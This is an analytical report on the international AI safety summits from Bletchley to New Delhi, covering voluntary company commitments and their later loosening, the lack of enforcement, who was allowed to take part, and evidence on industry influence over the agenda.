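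The study is relevant to the summits because ten of its sixteen companies are among the twenty that signed the commitments at Seoul or joined later. The Seoul text also has a paragraph on "current best practices" that covers the same eight subjects as the White House commitments, including the protection of model weights. Many companies that signed the Seoul commitments were therefore partly repeating promises they had already made in Washington.

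Wang and colleagues blamed much of the uncertainty on the design of the White House commitments, because the administration created no way to monitor them or inform the public about progress. They recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success and require companies to report what they have done. The Seoul commitments improved on the White House ones by requiring companies to publish a document by a particular date, but they did not specify what would make that document adequate.

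### Disputes over testing and disclosure

The earliest public dispute was about access for government testers. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access. Given this problem, Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson said the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

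Under the Seoul text, companies should "consider" the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including any by their home governments. The text does not repeat the Bletchley promise of access to models before release. Some companies did provide that access later, and before the end of 2024 the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of their release. Companies therefore seem to have kept the Bletchley promise late and selectively rather than abandoned it.

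A second dispute involved Google, which released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a short first safety report on it about three weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models went through safety checks by outside testers, among them Britain's institute. Google had earlier described the March release as experimental.

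The wording of the commitments does not settle who was right. Companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to "publicly report" its capabilities and limitations, but the text sets no deadline for reporting on an individual model. Google could therefore test a model properly, publish the results weeks after people had started using it, and still claim to have complied. The parliamentarians were more convincing about the purpose of reporting, since a safety report is most useful to the public before or at release. The Seoul text could have prevented the dispute by requiring publication by the day of release.

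### How companies loosened their frameworks

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to make its testing for disinformation risks voluntary, where it had been mandatory. Critics of AI's present harms had as much reason to object to the change in disinformation testing as people who worry about catastrophe.

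Google and Meta also qualified their commitments. Google's framework, published around the time of the Paris summit, said that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, reasoning that some measures do little good unless the whole field takes them. Meta promised certain protections against theft only as far as they were "commercially practicable". According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, by mid-2026 Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had also retreated from its own.

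Anthropic's revision mattered beyond the company because Anthropic was the first to publish such a framework and many others modelled theirs on it. Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, each new level of dangerous capability triggered stronger safeguards, and the company would pause if it could not put them in place. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. It divides safeguards into those Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do and those it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against theft by the most capable states is now one of the recommendations rather than part of the company's own plans.

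Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but that did not prove they were dangerous. Governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped, and some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide alone. Semafor reported that an executive also cited competition, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

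Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, add that a strict promise can discourage a company from admitting that the promise's conditions have been met. If declaring a model dangerous means very expensive safeguards or even a pause, the company has a motive to decide that the model is not quite dangerous enough. They also point out that a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. The pause commitment had therefore always been weaker than many people believed, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

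The two researchers disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a public report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. The researchers thought it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers disagreed, writing that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute wants Anthropic to restore the pause commitment.

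It is unclear whether these revisions broke the Seoul promise. Anthropic followed the procedure by publishing and explaining its changes. But a company that will no longer commit to stopping has moved away from a promise "not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks it cannot control. However, the Seoul text allows companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve. The promise to stop is in paragraph IV, so a company could argue that it was free to revise that too. If this reading is right, any company can drop the strongest promise in the commitments as long as it publishes an explanation.

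### Why nobody can enforce the promises

No court or regulator can enforce the Seoul commitments themselves, and the governments that announced them created no inspectorate, complaints procedure or penalty. Under the heading of accountability, companies agree to set internal rules and roles. They also agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in checking their adherence, which a company could do by saying that no outsiders are involved.

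Even a government that wanted to shame a company would have trouble proving that it had broken its promises. Companies set different thresholds, often without numbers, and report in different formats. They also revise their policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, four of them later than version 3.0. Frequent revision is sensible in a fast-moving field, and Anthropic's versions are at least public and numbered. But Stelling and colleagues warn that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker promise without a log of the changes and the reasons for them.

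Independent testing could supply some of the missing evidence, but companies decide which testers to let in. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld no further information important to its conclusions. That is encouraging about those four, but such assessments reveal nothing about companies that don't invite an assessor in. Companies have also given METR access and free use of their models for its research, so it has something to lose if relations with them sour.

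The Future of Life Institute found similar weaknesses elsewhere. Some developers pay their outside testers, and several companies disclose little about whether testers may publish freely. OpenAI told the institute that external testing of its model finished only after the model had been broadly used inside the company for a period. It also said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents.

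Competition makes these problems harder to fix voluntarily. A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals, as may a country that restricts its own developers. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support slowing or pausing development if other leading companies did the same, under terms that everyone could verify. None has offered to go first, which is reasonable for each company but means that none of them stops.

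Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor's are weak add to the problem. If one developer releases a risky model with weak protections, a second can use its clause to relax its own, and a third can then cite both to justify doing the same. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers feared a "race to the bottom".

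### The case for public promises

A safety promise can change what a company does even when there is no penalty for breaking it. Anthropic wrote that its framework worked as an "internal forcing function" because it made safeguards a condition of launching new models, so a large and growing organisation had to treat them as urgent. The company says this pushed it to develop better filters for blocking requests related to chemical and biological weapons, which it began using in May 2025. It also says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies. This is Anthropic's account of its own success, and it can't be tested against what would have happened without the policy. Still, the safeguards exist, and some competitors have introduced comparable filters.

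An employee who thinks a launch is reckless is also in a better position if the company has published a rule against it. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta full marks for protecting staff who report violations of safety commitments, and gave the other five companies zero. But this protection depends on how managers behave, and the reviewers found that how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had treated internal critics did not match their policies.

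Concern for their reputation may also push companies to keep their promises. Williams and Freund thought that if Anthropic had released a model in defiance of its old pause commitment, it would have faced intense public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators. They expect a much weaker reaction to a public risk report that admits to an unacceptable danger while defending the release. Published grades may have some effect too. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which produces the index, told Axios that it was influencing discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them had answered the latest survey, when at first there had been little interest. Tegmark is hardly a neutral judge of his own institute's index, however, and xAI stopped answering the survey in 2026.

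The record so far suggests that concern for their reputation is most likely to make companies keep a promise when doing so is not too burdensome. Anthropic kept its stronger weapons safeguards, which it said it had introduced at reasonable cost. It dropped its promise to pause before it had to act on it, and a pause could have made it fall behind the other leading developers. Companies also published frameworks fairly readily when a page of general principles was enough. Laws in California and the European Union now require the largest developers to have such frameworks, so some of them have legal duties on a subject where they had previously only made promises.

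## Who gets into the summits, and who is kept out?

Governments and the largest AI companies have had a place at every AI summit. Campaigners had few places at Bletchley Park and Seoul and many more in Paris and New Delhi, where the organisers let in the general public. But there is little evidence that the newcomers changed what governments agreed.

### Four degrees of participation

Hosts often describe their summits as multistakeholder, which means that governments, companies, civil society and researchers all take part. But taking part can mean very different things. A participant may only attend, or may also speak, although the negotiators may not be in the room. A participant may influence which subjects the host puts on the programme, usually weeks or months ahead, or may be able to change the wording of an agreement or refuse to accept it.

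| Summit | Attending | Speaking | Shaping the agenda | Deciding the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Invited guests | All groups on the first day; leaders, companies and a few campaigners on the second | The British government, which held consultations beforehand | Governments; also ten companies for the plan to test models |
| Seoul | Invited guests, with the leaders online | Leaders and company heads on the first day; a wider group on the second | The South Korean and British governments | Governments; companies for their own commitments |
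| Paris | Restricted at the main summit, wider at side events | All groups | France and India, with a steering committee and working groups | Governments |
| New Delhi | The general public, but no civil society on the leaders' day | All groups, across nearly 800 public events | The Indian government, with working groups and expert groups | Governments |

### The Bletchley guest list

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees at Bletchley includes 27 governments besides Britain, seven international organisations, 40 companies and industry bodies, and 46 bodies under the heading of academia and civil society. It doesn't show how many people each sent. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts the total at about 150 people, 50% more than the government had planned for.

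Academia and civil society therefore had more names on the list than industry did. But about half of the 46 are universities, learned societies or research institutes. Others are think tanks such as RAND, or grant-makers such as Open Philanthropy. The 46 also include Cohere for AI, the research arm of an AI company, and the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi laboratory that builds its own models and is listed among the companies for Seoul six months later. The rest are a fairly small number of rights groups and industry critics, including the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, and several organisations concerned mainly with catastrophic risks, such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute.

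The list includes the trade association techUK but no trade unions. Half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

Few people from the Global Majority attended either. Only six of the 46 academic and civil society bodies were from outside Europe and North America. The only African one was the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which is part of the African Union and not a campaign group. The list has three African governments (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and one from Latin America (Brazil). Chile is not on the list, but it also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

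### The open letter of October 2023

Two days before the summit, on 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published their open letter to Rishi Sunak. Its organisers were the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and the Open Rights Group, which defends privacy and free expression online. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* lists the signatories, who included the main American, European and international union confederations, which represent tens of millions of workers. Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Consumers International also signed, as did Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which both had places at Bletchley.

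The letter's signatories called the summit "a closed door event" and said that the government's involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". They also objected to the subject, which they described as speculation about remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The problems they cited were people losing their jobs because of an algorithm, lenders profiling people unfairly by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, discredited predictive policing, and a few large firms squeezing out small businesses and artists. They argued that dealing with these problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks. They wanted the communities most exposed to harm to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table".

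Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said that "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only people shaping the future of AI. Abby Burke, the Open Rights Group's policy manager, added in the group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* that government bodies in Britain were already using automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale".

The guest list fully supports the unions' complaint and largely supports the rights groups' complaint. It gives less support to the broader claim that the summit excluded critical expertise, since some of the industry's best-known critics attended. But those critics agreed with the letter. On the summit's first day, seven participating organisations and five individual participants issued a statement, published as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *UK AI Safety Summit Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023).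 They warned that their views were those of "a limited few", because the government had invited only a small part of civil society, and they asked for more people from outside the Global North. They also wanted enforceable regulation, starting with existing laws. One signatory, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, works on extreme risks, so the complaint did not come only from people who thought such risks were a distraction.

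Another signatory, Chinasa Okolo, told Scientific American, in *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, that the discussions concentrated on the risks of frontier models and left out, for example, the harms to data labellers, the workers who tag the data that models learn from. No organisation representing those workers was on the list.

### The government's defence

The UK government had responded to most of this criticism in advance. It wanted "a small and focused discussion" about frontier AI, and said that bias, misinformation and job losses were best left to existing international bodies and national policy. The Council of Europe, for example, was already negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. UKTN reported that Matt Clifford, who helped plan the meeting, told the public to expect a rough split between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society.

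The government also consulted people who would not be at Bletchley. It planned four official events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, and took questions from the public on social media. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, held a roundtable with civil society groups. By the eve of the summit, the government counted 24 events, with ministers at most of them.

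These consultations had little chance of shaping the agenda. The government had set the summit's objectives on 4 September and published the programme on 16 October. The techUK event took place on 17 October and the Royal Society's on 25 October. Participants called for a shared assessment of the evidence on AI risks, and at Bletchley the government announced one, a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. But the government wrote the summary of the consultations itself, a day before the summit began, and may already have been planning the report.

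### The closed second day

The summit opened with the publication of the Bletchley Declaration, as eNCA reported, so nothing said at the first day's roundtables could alter it. Campaigners, academics, companies and ministers sat together at those roundtables. The second day was more selective. Sunak was due to chair two sessions, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023). The first was for a small group of leaders from governments and international bodies. The second added the heads of the main AI companies and some academics and campaigners. Ministers from other countries met separately with Donelan and her colleagues.

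Only a few campaigners were present on the closed day. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute spoke to the leaders and chief executives. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), Kak mentioned being "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room" and warned that a handful of companies were gaining too much power over the economy and public life.

The official summary confirms that leaders, developers and civil society representatives met that day, and reports that "countries and companies participating" agreed the plan for government testing of new models. The resulting statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), names ten countries, the EU and ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) but no civil society organisation. Kak could attend and speak, but campaigners, unlike companies, had no part in the agreement.

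Most governments had no part in it either. Eighteen of the 28 countries behind the Bletchley Declaration are missing from the testing statement, including China, India and every participant from Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. The statement's participants say they will look to support testing in "developing country partners", so those countries may receive help under a plan that richer ones had agreed.

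Speaking had some effect on the official record. The chair's summary notes that many participants wanted governments to tackle current harms as well as frontier risks, and that several thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. But these were views for later summits to consider.

People without an invitation could go to the AI Fringe, a separate set of events where industry, academics and campaigners discussed more than frontier AI. Connected by Data ran the *People's Panel on AI* there, in which representative members of the public attended sessions, discussed them with trained facilitators and wrote recommendations for government, industry and others. The panel showed that ordinary people could follow the subject and reach a considered view within days. But its members attended the fringe, not the summit, and their report had no formal route into the negotiations.

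### Seoul: fewer people and an online leaders' meeting

The guest list for Seoul was much shorter, although CSIS described the invitation list as the same. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the participants.

| Type of organisation | Bletchley | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, including hosts | 28 | 20 |
| International organisations | 7 | 3 |
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 9 |
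| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 |

The Seoul list may be incomplete, because 27 countries endorsed the ministers' statement. On the list as it stands, academia and civil society's share of the organisations fell from 38% to 18%, while industry's stayed at roughly a third. The only two Korean organisations among the nine are universities.

The leaders at the 2024 Seoul summit met by video on the first evening. People who could not afford to travel could have joined online, but the hosts reserved the meeting for governments and what the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* called "a select number of global industry leaders". The company leaders were there to explain how they were keeping the promises they had made at Bletchley, and the announcement mentions nobody from civil society who might have questioned them. The ministers' meeting the next day included academics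 and civil society, according to the official programme.

The day before the summit, six South Korean organisations issued a joint statement, which the lawyers' association Minbyun published as *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They welcomed the idea of the meeting and wanted it to go beyond abstract principles. But they said that the government had not invited organisations critical of its AI policy, and that the official notice did not properly explain how the summit would work or which groups would take part. They argued that a secretive process makes the public less likely to trust the resulting rules.

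The Korean groups also objected to what the hosts meant by "inclusion", one of the summit's three themes. South Korea's science minister had spoken of sharing AI's benefits and respecting different languages and cultures. The groups wanted developing countries and marginalised people to take part in governing AI, "not just as beneficiaries or consumers", and called for an open forum in place of "an elite club of a few developed countries". Ten countries, all wealthy, signed the leaders' declaration the next day. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* reports that they promised to "actively" include a wide range of stakeholders in discussions about AI.

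### Paris: the steering committee and working groups

France did more than its predecessors to involve outsiders in the preparations. It set up a steering committee and five working groups, and the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* claims that more than 700 stakeholders took part in the groups. The government also consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. The press kit counts the two together, so it doesn't show how much of the advice came from each.

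One working group in the official preparations dealt with the future of work. Trade unions had complained in 2023 that Bletchley ignored this subject. *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, from the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, had described plans for the group to cover employment, training and the place of AI in social dialogue, the regular talks between employers, unions and governments.

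The committee and groups seem to have had real work to do. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says that they "led the summit outcomes". But Australia took part as a government, and a charity's experience may have differed. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) calls the Paris groups' effect "variable" and notes that France restricted access to the main summit. People could therefore contribute for months and still be absent when the leaders met. An opinion article in the Deccan Herald, *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, says that "the real discussions happened" at the side events in both Britain and France.

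### New Delhi: open doors and a closed day

The New Delhi summit was the first that members of the public could attend without an invitation. India also set up working and expert groups beforehand, and included sessions run by civil society in the main programme. Hickok and colleagues, who work for an Indian university centre and for an alliance of companies and rights groups, helped hold a side event with more than 400 experts. They credit India with creating more opportunities for researchers and campaigners from the Global Majority.

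The most detailed study of the programme is *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026), by Apar Gupta, founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. It looked at who was organising the 793 public events. National and state government bodies were involved in about 40%. Multinational companies and industry associations, including chambers of commerce, accounted for another 35%, leaving about a quarter for everyone else. Words such as "innovation", "growth" and "productivity" were common in the programme, while "human rights", "surveillance" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the most prominent sessions. Company heads had their own roundtable and shared a plenary with national leaders, but labour leaders and human rights defenders had nothing equivalent.

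These percentages need some caution because Gupta published them the day before the summit opened, so they describe the programme as planned. He doesn't explain how he classified events with several organisers, and a group "involved in organizing" a session may not have chosen all its speakers. He calls the study of wording a "rough keyword analysis". A quarter of the 793 events is still nearly 200, about twice as many as all the side events in Paris. Campaigners and independent researchers may have organised a small share of the events, but they very likely had more opportunities to speak than at any earlier summit.

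Those opportunities did not include access to the national leaders. On 19 February, the fourth day, heads of government and technology executives gathered to hear the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. Hickok and colleagues report that the organisers did not allow civil society to attend that day. In their view, India could withdraw civil society's place because it had granted that place without negotiating the terms. Alondra Nelson raised the exclusion on a panel with the journalist Karen Hao, which Alanoca and Okolo describe as the summit's only all-women panel. The organisers had scheduled the panel for the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

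The 600,000 recorded participants could enter the site, but the exclusion on the leaders' day kept people out of the room where leaders met companies. Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox," in which hosts invite civil society to speak on more and more panels but still largely keep it out of setting the agenda and making decisions.

### Dates, visas and cost

Timing and cost can keep people out of a summit even when the invitation is open. Nelson pointed out that the New Delhi summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which made it harder for many people from East Asia and Muslim countries to attend. Gupta reported that some hotel rooms in the city reached $6,000 a night. Those were the most expensive rooms, but high prices are a much greater obstacle for a small charity than for a technology company or a ministry.

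The Geneva summit may be even harder for people from the Global Majority to attend. Alanoca and Okolo warn about visas and the cost of visiting one of the world's most expensive cities, and want the organisers to help the participants who need it most. Citizens of most African and many Asian countries need a visa to enter Switzerland, and an application can require proof of funds and a confirmed purpose, and can take weeks. Governments have an advantage because many poorer countries already keep diplomats in Geneva for UN meetings, while campaigners and academics from those countries have to find the money and time themselves.

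The way hosts organise the summits adds to these costs. Hickok and colleagues write that because there is no settled way of choosing hosts or agendas, civil society can only react to each announcement, often at the last minute. A small organisation may need to apply for a travel grant before it knows whether it has a place. These warnings are plausible, but neither article counts the people who stayed away or reports what stopped them. Attendance figures by country and type of organisation, along with the number of visa refusals, would show how large the problem is.

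### A comparison from Dublin

The Irish government's International AI Summit, planned for 14 October 2026 in Dublin, was separate from the summit series. It was a one-day event for about 1,500 invited people, held during Ireland's presidency of the Council of the European Union, when Ireland was also chairing negotiations on changes to the EU's digital laws. *At Ireland's AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (Carolan, 2026) counted the speaking slots on the official agenda a few days beforehand. Companies or business groups had 37 of the 45 slots, European commissioners and members of the Irish government had seven, and a trade unionist had one. Civil society organisations and academics had none. A panel on AI in health included four drug and biotechnology companies but no patients' representative or health authority.

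Irish unions complained publicly in July that workers had no representation, even on a panel about AI in the workplace. In response, the organisers added someone from the Communications Workers' Union, which was to split a ten-minute slot equally with an employers' group. Some members of the same union helped organise a counter-summit.

The summit series looks fairly open compared with Dublin, but the figures measure different things. Carolan counted speaking slots, Gupta counted event organisers and the British government listed organisations. Dublin was also mainly a business event, with no international declaration to negotiate. It is most useful as a warning that a government can call a meeting a "summit" even when business has over 80% of the speaking slots.

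### Has wider attendance brought influence?

The claim that wider attendance hasn't brought wider influence is strongest for the texts of the declarations. Officials had circulated both the Paris and New Delhi texts before those summits opened. The New Delhi wording barely changed afterwards, so nobody who spoke at that summit can have altered its substance. The references to human rights and gender equality, which many of the newcomers would have wanted to keep, disappeared as attendance grew from about 1,000 to 600,000.

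Campaigners' influence over the agenda is harder to rule out. The open letter of 2023 demanded attention to work, discrimination and market power, and within fifteen months France had a working group on jobs and a statement that mentioned human rights and gender equality. Campaigners may have helped by putting pressure on governments or joining the working groups. But France had its own reasons to widen the agenda, and no public record links any sentence of the Paris statement to a campaigner's proposal. In New Delhi, outsiders had no effect on the declaration once it was circulating, but they could have influenced the voluntary schemes that working groups prepared.

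Organisations worried about catastrophic risk had a similar experience. Several attended Bletchley, where the agenda closely matched their concerns. The Future of Life Institute was also on the guest list for Seoul, but by Paris it was urging countries not to sign the summit's statement. Attending two summits had not kept the focus on catastrophic risk once a new host wanted to discuss something else. For both groups of critics, the host's priorities seem to have mattered more than attendance.

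Defenders of small meetings can reply that giving everyone influence would make agreement impossible. At Bletchley, the most exclusive summit after Seoul, China and the United States both accepted language on catastrophic harm, and ten governments and ten companies agreed in a day to a testing plan. Leaders and chief executives may also speak more frankly without an audience, and hosts have limited space.

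The record supports this argument only in part. Seoul was smaller than Bletchley, but several Bletchley signatories did not sign there. New Delhi was by far the largest summit and had the most signatories, although its text committed them to very little. Attendance probably has little effect either way, because officials do most of the negotiating beforehand. Limiting the number of negotiators may well make agreement easier, but that doesn't explain why others should see the draft only when it is too late to comment.

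The need to keep a summit small does not determine who should be invited. The Bletchley summit had places for 40 companies and industry bodies. The government could have given five of those places to trade unions, or to campaigners from Africa and Latin America, without making the meeting larger.

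## Do technology companies set the summit agenda?

Host governments have chosen the main theme of each AI summit, while technology companies have had more influence over the form of the safety promises. No public evidence shows that companies captured a summit in the scholarly sense. But the records that could show it, such as notes of private meetings and first drafts of the declarations, are mostly unavailable, so nobody can rule out capture.

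### What regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the public rules that govern it to serve its own interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper on regulating new technology, quotes the economist George Stigler, who wrote that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler described established firms that support strict rules, such as licences, to keep out new competitors. Later researchers extended the idea to companies that get rules weakened or prevent governments from making any.

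Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, call a policy regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. A government that writes a bad rule without any prompting from companies has made a mistake but hasn't been captured. Persuading ministers to adopt a good rule is ordinary consultation, which Wei and colleagues consider essential because companies often know things that officials don't.

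The definition is hard to apply to the summits because they make no binding rules. Capture there would have to be less obvious, such as a subject missing from the programme or a voluntary pledge where governments could have agreed on a law. People also disagree about what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute thinks a summit about extreme risks serves the public, while Amnesty International thinks it neglects the people AI is already harming. The two groups could agree on who lobbied whom and still disagree about whether companies had captured the summit.

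### What the experts told Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues held 17 online interviews in January and February 2024, about three months after Bletchley. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and researchers, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were in the United States, with a few in Britain and the European Union. The questions were about American policy on general-purpose AI, so the study is only indirectly relevant to the summits.

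In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence, meaning that companies shape which problems and remedies people discuss. Companies might, for example, hold workshops for policymakers on the main risks, or argue that regulation would hand victory to China. One interviewee thought that companies' emphasis on generating text and images let police, military and surveillance uses escape attention. Advocacy, which includes lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13 interviews, influence through academic research in ten, and companies' control over information about their own systems in nine.

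Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to shut out competitors, although this is what many people mean by capture. One of those three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered because the cost of training a leading model, which could reach a billion dollars, already kept newcomers out.

These numbers measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how often it changed a policy. The researchers showed interviewees a list of possible channels before asking which mattered most, which may have prompted some answers. They also did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Although the interviewees were worried, most did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy.

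### What a hundred news articles can show

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in the news. Abeba Birhane, who had called talk of extinction a smokescreen at the time of the Bletchley summit, led the study. The researchers listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, political donations and officials moving to jobs in industry, and then found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. In 49 articles they also found arguments that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

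The articles came from two sources:

- **A private collection (25 articles).** Researchers had shared news stories with one another in a discussion forum, and the team drew 25 at random from a set of 100. They had assembled that set from stories about regulation and capture, so it was bound to contain many examples.
- **Reuters (75 articles).** The team searched for news on AI policy in the United States, the EU and the UK from three periods around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. The first period also covered the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They kept only Reuters stories, narrowed these down by title, and sampled 75.

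The Reuters articles therefore date from around the summits but are not necessarily about them. A report on a copyright dispute could qualify if it appeared in the right months. In its summary, the research team describes all 100 articles as published around the summits and the AI Act talks, and the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* repeats this, but in the paper the team applies that description to only 75 of them. The New Delhi summit took place too late to be included.

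The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the private collection but only 3% of the Reuters sample, or about two articles. Two researchers labelled each article separately. Before they discussed their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then resolved their disagreements together and dropped any labels they could not agree on. This is a reasonable procedure, but so much initial disagreement suggests that the categories are hard to apply.

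The paper also uses a much broader idea of capture than Wei and colleagues do. One of its most common mechanisms is a company disregarding existing law, such as copyright or privacy law. That may be serious misconduct, but it isn't capture under the two-part definition unless it changes policy. Another mechanism is a government "adopting industry framing", although a government can independently reach the same opinion as a company. The 249 instances are best understood as reported behaviour that might contribute to capture.

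Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. News coverage could understate capture because reporters rarely learn about private meetings, or overstate it because they are drawn to conflict between companies and regulators. The Reuters articles from around the Paris summit contained about three mechanisms each, compared with two in the earlier periods. Company influence may have grown, or Reuters may have changed what it covered. In either case, the counts don't show what the governments would have done without the companies.

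### Executives as the accepted experts

Company leaders clearly gain influence at the summits by being treated as experts. Rishi Sunak organised Bletchley partly to help officials, experts and the industry better understand frontier AI, according to the Associated Press (Kinnard, 2023). On the second day, he interviewed Elon Musk in a live-streamed event. The conversation was light-hearted and touched more on pop culture than on policy, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. Friendly questions from a prime minister give the owner of an AI company authority, even if the conversation has no effect on policy.

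Experts in seven of the interviews by Wei and colleagues were concerned about the role of status. Some thought politicians liked being close to a "cool tech CEO", and others had heard executives dismiss outside experts as out of date. But people from industry often have real expertise. A former congressional staffer remembered a cryptocurrency hearing where a company's witnesses mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that suited their employer. An official with little technical knowledge would struggle to tell the two apart.

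Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found a similar pattern in the US Senate. In six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. They presented some ways of governing AI as natural and others as unworkable or even anti-American. The hearings were separate from the summits, but they show that a government can rely heavily on company witnesses even when it has months to look for others.

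### Amba Kak's speech at Bletchley

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute was one of three civil society representatives at the summit's closed second day. She spoke to the leaders and chief executives about economic power, rather than extreme risks or everyday harms such as biased software.

Kak said that a handful of companies owed their dominance to the data, computing power, talent and capital they had gathered through a surveillance-based business model, and that regulators had acted too late to prevent this. She objected to the "linearity and inevitability" of discussions about AI, including those at the summit, where people assumed that larger models were more capable and that models would keep growing. Building ever larger models increases demand for resources that few companies control. Her examples were Nvidia's near-monopoly on chips, the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft,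 and the largest technology firms' private datasets.

She told the leaders that governments had begun to act outside the summit. President Biden's recent executive order encouraged the US Federal Trade Commission to consider rules on fair competition in AI, American officials were looking at competition in government purchasing, and the British competition authority had published a report on large language models. In her view, concentrated power was bad for innovation and national security, deepened global inequality, and created single points of failure that could threaten the financial system. Most importantly, it was bad for democracy. She wanted people who represented the public to drive the conversation, rather than private interests with "direct conflicts of interest in the outcome". She hoped the meetings in Korea and France would include more of the people AI affects and would be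 "designed to contest, rather than reinforce, concentration of power".

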